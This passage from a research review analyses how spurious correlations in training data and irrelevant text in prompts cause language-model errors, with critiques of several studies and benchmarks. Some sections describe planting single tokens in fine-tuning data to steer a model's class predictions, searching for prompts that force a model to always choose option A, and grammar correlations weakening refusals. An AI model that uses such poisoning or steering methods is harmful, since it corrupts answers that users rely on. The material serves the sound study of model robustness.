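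In the group with the rarest answers, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared on average in 26% of the documents about the subject, far above the right answer's share. This fits a model strongly biased toward words that often appear with the subject, but it also fits one that hasn't learned the answer and produces a reasonable guess.

Kang and Choi fine-tuned the models on some of the facts and then tested them on those same facts. The models still did worse on the ones that were rare in the Pile. This could mean that associations learned in pretraining interfered with fine-tuning, but the models had also been trained on the common facts more often, which could explain the same result.

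The inference test of McKenna and colleagues avoids this difficulty because the question supplies everything the model needs, so ignorance of the fact cannot explain a wrong answer. One of their results also counts against the rarity explanation. When they replaced the names in genuine implications with unrelated names of the same type, GPT-3.5 recognised 66.5% of the implications with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. LLaMA and PaLM also recognised more with rare names. If errors came only from lack of exposure, the common names should have been easier. However, when the models said yes, they were slightly more often right with common names, so some of the difference may be greater caution with those names.

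To tell whether errors on facts depend on the ratio of wrong to right documents or on exposure to the right answer, a researcher would need to vary one while holding the other fixed. Suppose one fact has 19 documents for the right answer and 246 for the wrong one, and a second fact has 1,900 and 24,600. The ratio is the same, but the model has had a hundred times as many chances to learn the second fact. The error rates should match if only the ratio matters, and the second should be much lower if only exposure matters. In a natural corpus, such facts will usually differ in other ways too, since a subject with a hundred times as many documents is more famous. GPT-J's answer about Bell Labs is suggestive, because 1,744 documents mention Bell Labs together with Nokia, but nobody knows how many of them state who owns it.

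### Planting an imbalance

A researcher who writes the training data can choose both counts. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built pairs of statements that share most of their text but have different answers. For example, "Happy New" leads to "Year", and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". The main experiment used random strings of tokens as statements, so the models could not have already learned anything about them. One statement in each pair was more common than the other, by a ratio P that ranged from 2:1 to 100:1.

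The researchers measured how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gave that answer to the common question, where it was right. This relative rate, R, rose with the imbalance, and they summarise the relationship as

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants that they fitted to the results. Under this rule, each doubling of the imbalance adds the same amount to the error rate. The rate also rose when the words that distinguish the two questions made up a smaller part of the text. Zhang and colleagues give an informal example with GPT-4o. Told briefly that someone puts a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it gave a 0% chance that the cat would be alive on opening. When the description of the box was longer, it said 50%, although the cat was still dead.

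In the printed examples, the rare statement appears once while the number of common statements grows. The model's exposure to the rare fact stays the same, so a rising error rate must come from the added common statements. This comparison, which a natural corpus could not supply, shows that the frequency of other statements can cause errors about a fact.

It is less clear whether the model has learned the rare fact but a stronger association overrides it. In one fine-tuning task, five statements about unrelated events all had the answer "Dubai", and a sixth had "Istanbul". Nothing about the events pointed to either city, so the model could only learn the exception by memorising it. If it failed to do so, "Dubai" would be a good guess, and a better one as the share of "Dubai" answers grew.

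The law also deserves some caution. Fitted to the random strings, it predicted error rates in fine-tuning tasks with an average relative error of 8.0%. But a straight line on a logarithmic scale must fail somewhere, since the rate of wrong answers cannot grow without limit. Such a line also rises by the same amount each time the ratio doubles. In the 2024 study, GPT-J's relative rate on a similar task about the location of events rose from 40.2% at 25:1 to 52.4% at 50:1 and 76.0% at 100:1, so the second doubling added about twice as much as the first.

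Both overshadowing papers report that larger models do worse, and the law includes a term for model size. The 2024 paper offers little evidence for this. The Pythia models differ mainly in size, and their average rate on random strings was 77.3% for the smallest model and 82.1% for one about seventeen times larger. The rate barely changed among the four smaller sizes, and at a ratio of 100:1 the smallest model did worse than the largest. Most of the apparent effect comes from comparing Pythia with other families, which also differ in many other ways.

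Imbalance is probably not the only reason models learn the wrong thing from a statement. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) concluded that models fine-tuned on new facts tend to learn which words occur together instead of the facts themselves. That is enough to answer a simple question, but not to reason with the fact in a new way. A model could therefore pass a direct test of a planted fact after learning only a correlation.

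### A grammatical pattern for each relation

Shaib and colleagues planted a correlation between grammar and subject matter in the experiment where OLMo-2 answered "France" to a nonsense prompt about Paris. They took facts about places, people, organisations and creative works from Wikipedia. They gave each kind of relation, such as a place's country or a film's genre, its own *template*, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The researchers wrote some of the sentences, had Claude Sonnet write the rest, and checked them by hand. The training set had 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects, covering 17 kinds of relation.

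They then tested each fact with five prompt variants. In the in-domain condition, they based the variants on the template that went with the relation in training. In the cross-domain condition, they used a template from another relation, so a question about a country might take the form that had always gone with genres. The table gives the scores of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions.

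| Variant | Example for the country relation | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.13 | 0.24 |
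| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy on the exact wording fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another relation. It also fell for the smaller models, from 0.92 to 0.51 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.93 to 0.42 at 1 billion. The versions without instruction training gave similar results. Larger models handled in-domain paraphrases much better than smaller ones did, but they did not handle a change of template much better.

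The high antonym scores are less alarming than they look, because some of the 0.93 may come from prompts whose meaning hardly changed. For example, "lack a superficial detachment" contains two negatives, so it stays close in meaning to the original. Another example in the paper, "rarely connects to", is closer to a real opposite.

The disfluent row is a bigger problem for the grammatical explanation. These prompts keep the exact sequence of parts of speech, so a model that relied on that sequence alone should have done well on them in-domain. The 13-billion-parameter model scored only 0.13 in-domain, compared with 0.24 with the template of a different relation, so by this measure the trained sequence did not help. When OLMo-2 answered "France" to nonsense about Paris, it may have relied mostly on the ordinary association between the two names.

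Shaib and colleagues suggest that the models learned the pattern only in well-formed sentences. The models may instead have learned small words as well as grammar. The synonym version in the table keeps most of the sentence's frame, including "is" and "to have a", while the nonsense version keeps little more than "to". An experiment could test this by changing the small words while keeping the sentence fluent.

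#### Is the planted cue spurious?

The prompts in the table are deliberately vague. Shaib and colleagues worded every template as a neutral association between subject and object, because a phrase such as "is located in" would have revealed the subject area. But neutral wording leaves the intended relation unclear, since Paris is associated with France, the Seine and Haussmann. In the training set, the template was the only part of the wording that reliably indicated which kind of answer to give.

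For some of the answers marked wrong, the model seems to have learned in training which question each template stood for, and answered that question at the test. Given "United Kingdom" and the template for countries, a model was supposed to say "London" and said "England". Given "Catalonia" and the template for what kind of thing something is, it was supposed to say "Spain" and said "province". "Province" is a sensible answer to the question that template had always stood for, but the scoring counted it as a failure.

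If nothing else in a prompt identifies the relation, the template helps determine which answer is right, as a column heading determines what belongs in a column. Shaib and colleagues formally define a template as spurious if it is much more frequent in one domain than in the dataset as a whole. Any informative feature would pass that test, so the definition cannot exclude templates like this.

The objection has limits. Each subject appeared in only about two training examples on average, so the name alone may often have been enough to determine the answer, making the template redundant. The experiment also shows that a model will learn to use grammatical form as a sign of what a question is about, and that this will override an association between two names. This would do harm if a prompt's grammar were typical of a different question from the one its words expressed. A cleaner experiment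 would state the relation explicitly, as in "the capital of", and vary the grammar around it.

#### The test on ordinary instruction data

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They used FlanV2, a collection of instruction-training tasks, each with a small set of fixed prompt templates. These prompts do state the task, for instance to classify a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. OLMo-2-7B had been trained on FlanV2. On the tweets, its accuracy with synonym prompts was 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.36 and GPT-4o-mini's from 1.00 to 0.44, while Llama-4-Maverick's stayed at 0.33.

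The in-domain label has a different meaning here, because the researchers could not determine which templates had gone with which examples in training. Instead, they counted a combination of example and template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with the template's original wording, and as cross-domain if it failed. They left out examples that the model answered correctly with every template. A model that fails with one wording will tend to fail with a near-synonym of that wording too, whatever the reason for the first failure. Some gap between the two groups was inevitable, so its size doesn't show how much of it is due to grammar.

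OLMo's scores also don't match the researchers' proposed profile for reliance on grammar, which requires high in-domain accuracy even on nonsense. On the tweets, its in-domain accuracy on nonsense was 0.15. Several scores for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Maverick are exactly what six, eight or nine cases would produce, so they probably rest on very few examples. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that those models were trained on FlanV2. The researchers did not test reasoning models.

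They also report that correlations between grammar and subject matter can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### A single planted token

A planted cue is easier to interpret if the rest of the text is enough to determine the answer. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Brown University that brings together several related papers, uses cues of this kind. Mateos Salles inserted tokens such as a date, a country name or a piece of HTML code into training examples of one class. For example, a date might appear only in favourable film reviews. The date has no bearing on the writer's opinion, which is still clear from the rest of the review. Such correlations could plausibly arise by accident, since text from the web often contains leftover HTML.

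The thesis concentrates on *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap and popular form of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA keeps W as it is and learns a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The *rank*, r, limits how complex the correction can be. For d = 4,096, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers in the matrix, while LoRA adjusts 8,192 at rank 1 and 524,288 at rank 64.

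Adding a single token to a new text was enough to move the fine-tuned model's answer to the class that the token had accompanied in training. The token's type and position made little difference. Longer training and larger models did not prevent the effect, and DoRA, a variant of LoRA, had the same weakness.

A higher rank made the model rely more on the planted tokens when the training examples contained little spurious text, but made it more robust when they contained a lot. Mateos Salles explains this with a theory in which features compete for the few directions that a low-rank correction can use. One plausible reading is that a correction needs a higher rank to pick up a faint cue in addition to the real task, whereas a strong cue fills a low-rank correction and leaves room for the task only at a higher rank. Advice to raise or lower the rank would be wrong for some datasets, and a practitioner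 who doesn't know about the cue cannot tell which advice applies.

The thesis also tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, by giving them examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them. Spurious cues in those examples did not produce a consistent shortcut. A correlation that is easy to learn through fine-tuning may therefore have much less effect when it appears only in the prompt, at least in models of this kind.

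### From planted correlations to natural ones

In the planted experiments, researchers added a correlation to the training text and wrong answers followed, which shows that such correlations can cause errors. The corpus studies show that models trained on natural text make many errors of the kind these correlations would produce. Together, the results suggest that some factual errors are more than gaps in knowledge, and that learned associations also mislead models outside artificial settings.

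They don't establish how many errors have this cause. In 38% of GPT-J's wrong answers, the answer it gave shared more documents with the subject than the right answer did. That figure is best read as an upper limit on errors from this one source. The other 62% can't be explained by the wrong answer appearing more often with the subject, at least as measured by document counts, and some of the 38% must be guesses about facts the model never learned. Other associations, such as a city's general link with births or deaths, could cause further errors that these counts miss.

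We also can't assume that the planted effects carry over to pretraining, because most natural cues have exceptions. In Shaib and colleagues' data, a template always appeared with its relation, and in the thesis the token appeared in only one class. The overshadowing law carried over from random strings to fine-tuning on invented facts, but its developers say they cannot measure the popularity of real knowledge precisely enough to apply it to a large natural corpus. The most direct way to test for such effects in pretraining would be to pretrain an open model twice, the second time without the documents behind one suspected association but still with the documents that state the fact. If the error disappeared in the second model, that would show that the association caused it.

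## Experiments that add irrelevant text to a question

An invariance test adds irrelevant text to a question to check whether that cue in the prompt changes the model's answer. This takes far less compute than pretraining a model twice to test one suspected association.

### Distracting sentences in school arithmetic

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added an irrelevant sentence to word problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. They named the resulting test set GSM-IC, for Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model has to work out Jessica's age (24). The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father.

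The researchers started with 100 problems and used templates to make 58,052 versions, each with one added sentence. They varied whether the sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned one of the problem's characters, and whether its number was similar in size to the numbers in the problem. They checked by hand that the additions did not change the solutions.

They then tested two OpenAI models of the time on 4,000 of these versions. When the prompt included an example solved step by step, code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. The sample had about 40 altered versions of each problem, and the model solved all of them for only 6% of the problems.

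Some wrong answers used the irrelevant number. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence was about her neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. In one attempt, Maria bought soap every 10 months and the answer was $960. Another attempt didn't use the 10 but counted twelve bars instead of six.

The fall in accuracy from 95.0% to 72.4% probably overstates the effect of the irrelevant sentences. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. Step-by-step prompting scored only about 60% on the larger set those problems came from, so some of the successes on the original wording were probably lucky, and almost any change to the prompt would have turned a few of them into errors.

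Comparing different kinds of added sentence avoids this issue, because every version of the question contains an added sentence. Accuracy was lower when the sentence could more easily be mistaken for part of the problem. The model solved 80.7% of problems when the sentence was off topic, but 63.1% when it was on topic. Mentioning one of the problem's characters lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 68.3%, and including a number similar in size to those in the problem lowered it from 74.6% to 70.2%.

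GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark also based on GSM8K, included a test that added a clause irrelevant to the calculation. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, cite performance losses of up to 65% from such "non-operational" statements. These early results established that one irrelevant statement could reduce performance, but provided less evidence about how the loss grows with the number of distractors or where in the reasoning it occurs.

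### Problems built from a graph

To study both questions, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, had a program construct each problem from a graph. Every node in the graph is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first helps to determine the second. They named the benchmark GSM-DC, for Grade School Math with Distracting Context. One of its problems, in slightly simpler wording, is:

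> The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Engineering Campus has 4. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The number of seafood supermarkets on the Arts Campus equals the Science Park's Zion Markets plus the Arts Campus's T&T Supermarkets and meat markets. The Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. How many meat markets does the Arts Campus have?

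The graph has five nodes. The benchmark does all arithmetic modulo 5, keeping only the remainder after division by 5, so that numbers stay small.

| Node | Quantity | Arrows from | Value | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T&T Supermarkets, Arts Campus | none | 3 | yes |
| B | Zion Markets, Science Park | A | 3 + 1 = 4 | yes |
| C | Meat markets, Arts Campus | B | 4 × 4 = 16, or 1 | yes (the answer) |
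| D | Seafood supermarkets, Arts Campus | A, B, C | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or 3 | no |
| E | T&T Supermarkets, Engineering Campus | none | 4 | no |

The solution path is A → B → C. Arrows may run from this path to a distractor, such as D, but never from a distractor to the path. The program can therefore add any number of distractors without changing the answer, and it can lengthen the path separately.

Because the program knows the path, it can also grade the working. Yang and colleagues give each solution three scores, each of which is either 0 or 1:

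- *Step accuracy* requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the solution has already defined.
- *Path accuracy* requires the solution to use every necessary dependency and no unnecessary node, whether or not the arithmetic is right.
- *Extraction answer accuracy* requires only the right final answer.

If a solution follows A → B → C but gives C as 2 instead of 1, it passes on path and fails on the other two scores. A solution that also calculates D before correctly answering 1 fails on path. The path score therefore detects attention to irrelevant material even when that material doesn't cause a wrong answer.

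The researchers tested six models on problems with two to five steps and between one and 15 distractors, using 100 problems per condition. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. All three scores declined, but accuracy fell less for final answers than for the working, perhaps because there are only five possible answers and a faulty calculation can easily end on the right one.

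The trend is more informative than the scores, because a model that fails more than half of five-step problems with a single distractor is probably also having trouble with the unfamiliar arithmetic and the strict format. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0, when it is 4 modulo 5.

Yang and colleagues also report that the error rate grows roughly as a power of the number of distractors, m:

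E(m) ∝ m^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, they give δ as about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems, and conclude that longer reasoning is more vulnerable. But the five-step figure doesn't match the accuracies above. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by almost four between one distractor and 15, but Grok's error rate rose from 57% to 81%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. Accuracy clearly falls as distractors are added, but this formula doesn't reliably predict by how much. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on problems generated by the same program, which made it more robust.

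### Misleading remarks in medical questions

Vishwanath and colleagues applied the method to medicine. Their benchmark, MedDistractQA, adds a remark to multiple-choice questions modeled on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They instructed GPT-4o to write a clinically irrelevant remark for each question, using a medical term from one of the wrong options.

There are two sets of remarks. In the Nonliteral set, a clinical term appears in a non-clinical sense, as in "The patient's zodiac sign is Cancer". In the Bystander set, a medical condition affects a person or animal other than the patient, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

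One question describes a boy with painful urination and asks what sort of virus is responsible. The added remark says he joked about a mystery novel with a plot as twisted as single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o described the remark as a direct clue and chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, while noting that this virus isn't typically associated with urinary infections.

Reading the remark as a clue makes some sense in an exam question, since examiners seldom include a detail for no reason. But the remark also repeats words from the option that GPT-4o chose, so contextual entrainment could have raised that option's score without any reasoning about clues. Testing a similar remark with a medical term that appears in none of the options would help distinguish these explanations.

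Accuracy fell by between 2.2% and 17.8% with nonliteral remarks, depending on the model, and by between 1.3% and 17.9% with bystander remarks. The average losses were:

| Models | Nonliteral | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Open, general | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| Open, fine-tuned on medical text | 10.0% | 9.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, both reasoning models from early 2025, were among the most robust. Medical fine-tuning made no significant difference overall. Models that did better on the original questions lost less accuracy when irrelevant text was added, and original accuracy accounted for roughly half of the variation in robustness. The proprietary models' advantage may therefore come mostly from greater medical knowledge, since answers based on weak knowledge are easier to change.

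Vishwanath and colleagues argue that models lack clinicians' ability to filter out irrelevant information. Shi and colleagues, however, cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems. A fair comparison would test clinicians on the same altered questions.

### Gibberish and the two-sided effect

The made-up words in *The Illusion of Robustness* don't suggest any answer, unlike the distractors in MedDistractQA, which suggest a particular wrong one. Zhang and colleagues generated a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings, each three to eight letters long, excluding any that resembled common English words. They assembled these strings into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each and placed one before each question as a separate message.

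The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and two open-ended ones, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA Verified. Each benchmark supplied 500 questions, except GPQA-Diamond, which supplied 190. Every model answered each question alone 20 times and twice after each of the ten contexts, giving 20 answers per question in each condition. The models ran with reasoning turned off, or at its lowest setting if it could not be turned off.

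#### The two scores

Let s_i0 be the probability that a model answers question i correctly on its own, and s_ij the probability after context j. With M contexts, the change for that question is

Δ_i = (1/M) Σ_j s_ij − s_i0

*Instability* is the mean absolute change over all N questions:

INS = (1/N) Σ_i |Δ_i|

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the tenth of questions with the lowest Δ_i. If that tenth contains m questions,

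WTD = −(1/m) Σ Δ_i, summed over those m questions

The table gives an invented example with ten questions.

| Question | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with gibberish | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | −50 |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | +40 |
| 4 | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| 5 to 8 | 100% each | 100% each | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | 0% each | 0% each | 0 |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 0 |

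The average is unchanged because the gains and losses each total 60 points. Instability is (50 + 10 + 40 + 20) / 10 = 12 points. The worst tenth is one question, the first, so worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

#### Removing chance

Models give varying answers to the same question, so neither score would be zero even if the gibberish had no effect. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its accuracy on two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average through chance alone. Chance inflates worst-tail degradation even more, because that score uses only the questions with the largest apparent losses.

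To estimate how much of each score was due to chance, the researchers randomly drew mock "with" and "without" groups from only the answers given without gibberish, and calculated both scores. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the observed scores. The correction is large. On GPQA, the worst tenth for gpt-5.5 appeared to lose 28.9 points, but chance alone would have produced a loss of 16.8, which leaves about 12 points.

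As a second check, they used half of the answers to select the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss. The loss for gpt-5.5 on GPQA was 15.6 points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 24.4). If anything, this method should underestimate the loss, because an imperfect ranking will miss some of the questions with the largest true losses. The effect on gpt-5.5 is therefore real, but its size is uncertain.

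#### Results

The table gives each model's largest value across the four benchmarks, in percentage points. The last two columns are corrected for chance.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
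| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

Average accuracy usually changed little, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA from text that contains no information. On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that degraded most accounted for 88.3% of the change. A small drop in accuracy does not always indicate robustness. On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 answered only 3.8% of questions correctly without the added text, so it had little accuracy to lose.

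The affected questions differed from model to model. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Noise could have hidden a real correlation, so the researchers also compared separate halves of each model's own answers. On MMLU-Pro, those correlations averaged 0.73. Gibberish therefore disturbs largely the same questions each time a given model is tested, but knowing those questions barely helps predict which ones it will disturb for another model. Even the original and post-trained versions of one Gemma model had a correlation of only 0.01. Nobody can compile a general list of fragile questions, and a developer would have to repeat the test after updating a model.

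The length of the gibberish also mattered. Ten tokens were enough to cause some instability. For gpt-5.4, worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while for gpt-5.5 it levelled off after 100. Longer text also affected different questions. The changes in gpt-5.4 with ten tokens had a correlation of only 0.08 with the changes with 10,000.

Contextual entrainment cannot explain much of this, because the made-up words are not plausible answers to the questions. One example suggests that a small disturbance may be enough to cause an error. When asked to compute 22 / 2 + 9 without gibberish, gpt-5.4 began with the wrong option, 19, then worked through the sum, reached 20 and corrected itself. With gibberish, it again began with 19, but its working also ended at 19. The instructions asked for an answer along with a brief explanation, so the model could give an answer before doing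 the arithmetic. On the MMLU-Pro questions where gpt-5.4's accuracy fell by more than 20 points, gpt-5.5 labeled 61.6% of the new errors as calculation mistakes.

Models that performed better were not always more stable. In a separate test on smaller open models, post-training raised gemma-4-12B's accuracy from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Worst-tail degradation for Qwen3.5-9B rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points.

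### Unrelated prompts that help

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for meaningless text that reliably improves answers. They had Qwen3.5-27B write 24 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question, and told it to avoid anything related to the task. A filter rejected prompts with forbidden words, such as "number" or "calculate" for mathematics. The remaining text was mostly about tone, ritual, persona and formatting, along with a request to answer the question directly.

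The researchers scored each prompt by the target model's accuracy on questions with known answers, kept the best five, and had Qwen write 24 variations on them. After three rounds, they used one set of questions to choose the best prompt and tested it on another set. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. PromptWizard is a program that explicitly optimises prompts for the task.

| Model | Best of seven standard prompts | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompt |
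|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The two larger models did much better with the unrelated prompts than with any standard one, and the two small models did about equally well with both kinds. However, these comparisons between prompts do not show how much a prompt improves on the bare question. The standard prompts may also have lowered performance. Qwen3.5-27B solved only 47 to 83% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K with the standard prompts, while the much smaller OLMo-3-7B solved about 90% with an unrelated prompt.

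The irrelevance of the winning prompts is also debatable. The researchers found them no closer in meaning to the task descriptions than random text was. That comparison measures subject matter, but a prompt about rituals can still affect an answer's length or form. When the researchers replaced nearly all the prompts' content with gibberish and kept only the words needed to specify the output format, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on GPQA, compared with 54.4% for the coherent prompts and 41.1% for the best standard prompt. The subject matter therefore seems to have contributed little on that benchmark.

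Question format may also explain why the prompts transferred badly. OLMo-3-7B solved 89.7% of GSM8K problems with prompts found for GSM8K, but only 14.2% with prompts found for medical questions. The medical questions were multiple-choice, so those prompts may have encouraged replies that made no sense for arithmetic.

Content did matter when the researchers searched for prompts that would make a model choose option A regardless of the question. Prompts on the theme of being first made Qwen3.5-27B choose A on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% when it was told outright to pick the first answer and 56.7% with gibberish prompts. These results show that a search with labelled answers can find an unrelated prompt that has this effect, but they don't measure the effect of unrelated text that nobody has selected.

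### From test questions to ordinary prompts

If a model's answer changes when researchers add text to an otherwise identical question, that is good evidence that the text caused the change, provided that the experiment accounts for chance. How often this happens to users is harder to say, because researchers chose both the questions and the distractors. In medicine, the artificial remarks may even mislead, because a real patient's comment about a relative's illness can be important when a disease runs in families. A model that learned to ignore all mentions of other people would miss this information.

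Gibberish is even less like an ordinary prompt, but Zhang and colleagues also tried web pages, random real tokens, and conversations made up of other benchmark questions with their answers. All of these made gpt-5.4 unstable, the conversations most of all, which is worrying for anyone who asks unrelated questions in one chat. The different kinds of text affected some of the same questions, but the average correlations were only 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so testing with gibberish only weakly predicts which answers a web page would change.

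Text related to the question can lower average accuracy far more. In a test described in the technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), documents that were retrieved for a question but did not contain its answer reduced scores by 30 to 40% relative to the same test without documents. The prompt also included four worked examples whose documents did contain the answers, which may have led the model to look for answers in documents that had none. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), hard negatives, which are distractors made to resemble the material that would answer the question, cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0.

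The average is still a reasonable guide for a developer deciding whether to add the same text to every prompt. Someone with a single question has more reason to care about the worst-affected questions, because gains on other questions don't help if their own answer becomes wrong. For every 1,000 questions asked, gpt-5.5's loss of 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth would mean about 12 fewer right answers within that tenth, and Mistral Large 3's loss of 53.2 points would mean about 53 fewer.

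Those figures also come from models that used little or no reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues raised gpt-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low, both of its scores fell sharply, which closed most of the gap with gpt-5.5.

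## Reasoning models and agents given distracting material

A little reasoning before the answer made gpt-5.4 much less sensitive to gibberish. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to reason before they answer, often for thousands of tokens. This text, called a reasoning trace, gives a model room to notice that a sentence in the prompt is irrelevant. It also gives the model more chances to bring that sentence into its reasoning, where it can affect everything that follows. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

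### A counting task with the answer 2

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest task, the prompt begins with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. One to five distractors appear between the two sentences, either made-up numerical statements, such as probabilities, or snippets of Python code. There are 2,500 questions with each kind of distractor.

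The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the first, they requested a given amount, either with a token budget and words ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink", or with the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models. In the second, they specified no length, collected five answers to each question from each model, and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning. The table shows the results with numerical distractors.

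| Model | Asked to reason for longer | Own longer answers compared with its shorter ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | from nearly 100% to about 85–90% | similar decline |
| DeepSeek R1 | no such decline | from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| o3 | stable | slight decline |

With Python code as the distractor, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% when it was asked to reason for longer. R1's accuracy did not change significantly, and o3's improved, though from a lower starting point.

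The reasoning traces often started with the distractors, turned to the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors. The models seemed to treat everything in the prompt as relevant, much as GPT-4o treated an irrelevant remark in a medical question as a clue.

Another version of the task imitates famous paradoxes. In one question, a room of people has a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models recognised the birthday paradox from training and began the complicated calculation that usually goes with it. More distractors tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

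#### What ranking by length can show

R1's fall from 70% to 30% is the most striking of these results, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. Suppose a model either gets the correct answer, 2, immediately or struggles and writes a long trace. If the struggling attempts would be right 30% of the time when cut short and 50% of the time when continued, the short answers would score 100% and the long ones 50%, even though the extra reasoning had helped.

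Asking a model to reason longer is closer to a real experiment than observing how long it reasons, because the researchers set the length. One flaw is that a word like "ultrathink" may itself suggest that the question is hard. Opus 4 did worse under both methods, so there is fairly good evidence that longer reasoning harms it on this task, but the evidence for R1 is much weaker.

A third task, a set of logic-grid puzzles, supports this caution. R1's longer answers were less accurate at every grid size. Only the largest grids had no distracting clues, so longer answers can be worse even when nothing distracts the model.

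Gema and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on GSM-IC, the school arithmetic problems with one irrelevant sentence. This is possibly because those problems require some calculation, whereas the counting task requires almost none, so there is little to reason about at length except the distractors.

### Predicting a student's grade

In a more realistic task, Gema and colleagues had models predict the grades of 500 students, on a scale from 0 to 10, from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress. Hours of study had the highest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73, while several other features had little or none.

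When Opus 4 did not reason, its predictions depended mostly on hours of study. As its reasoning grew longer, the predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also did worse when asked to reason for longer, but Qwen3-32B did better, and most models showed no clear trend when they chose how long to reason.

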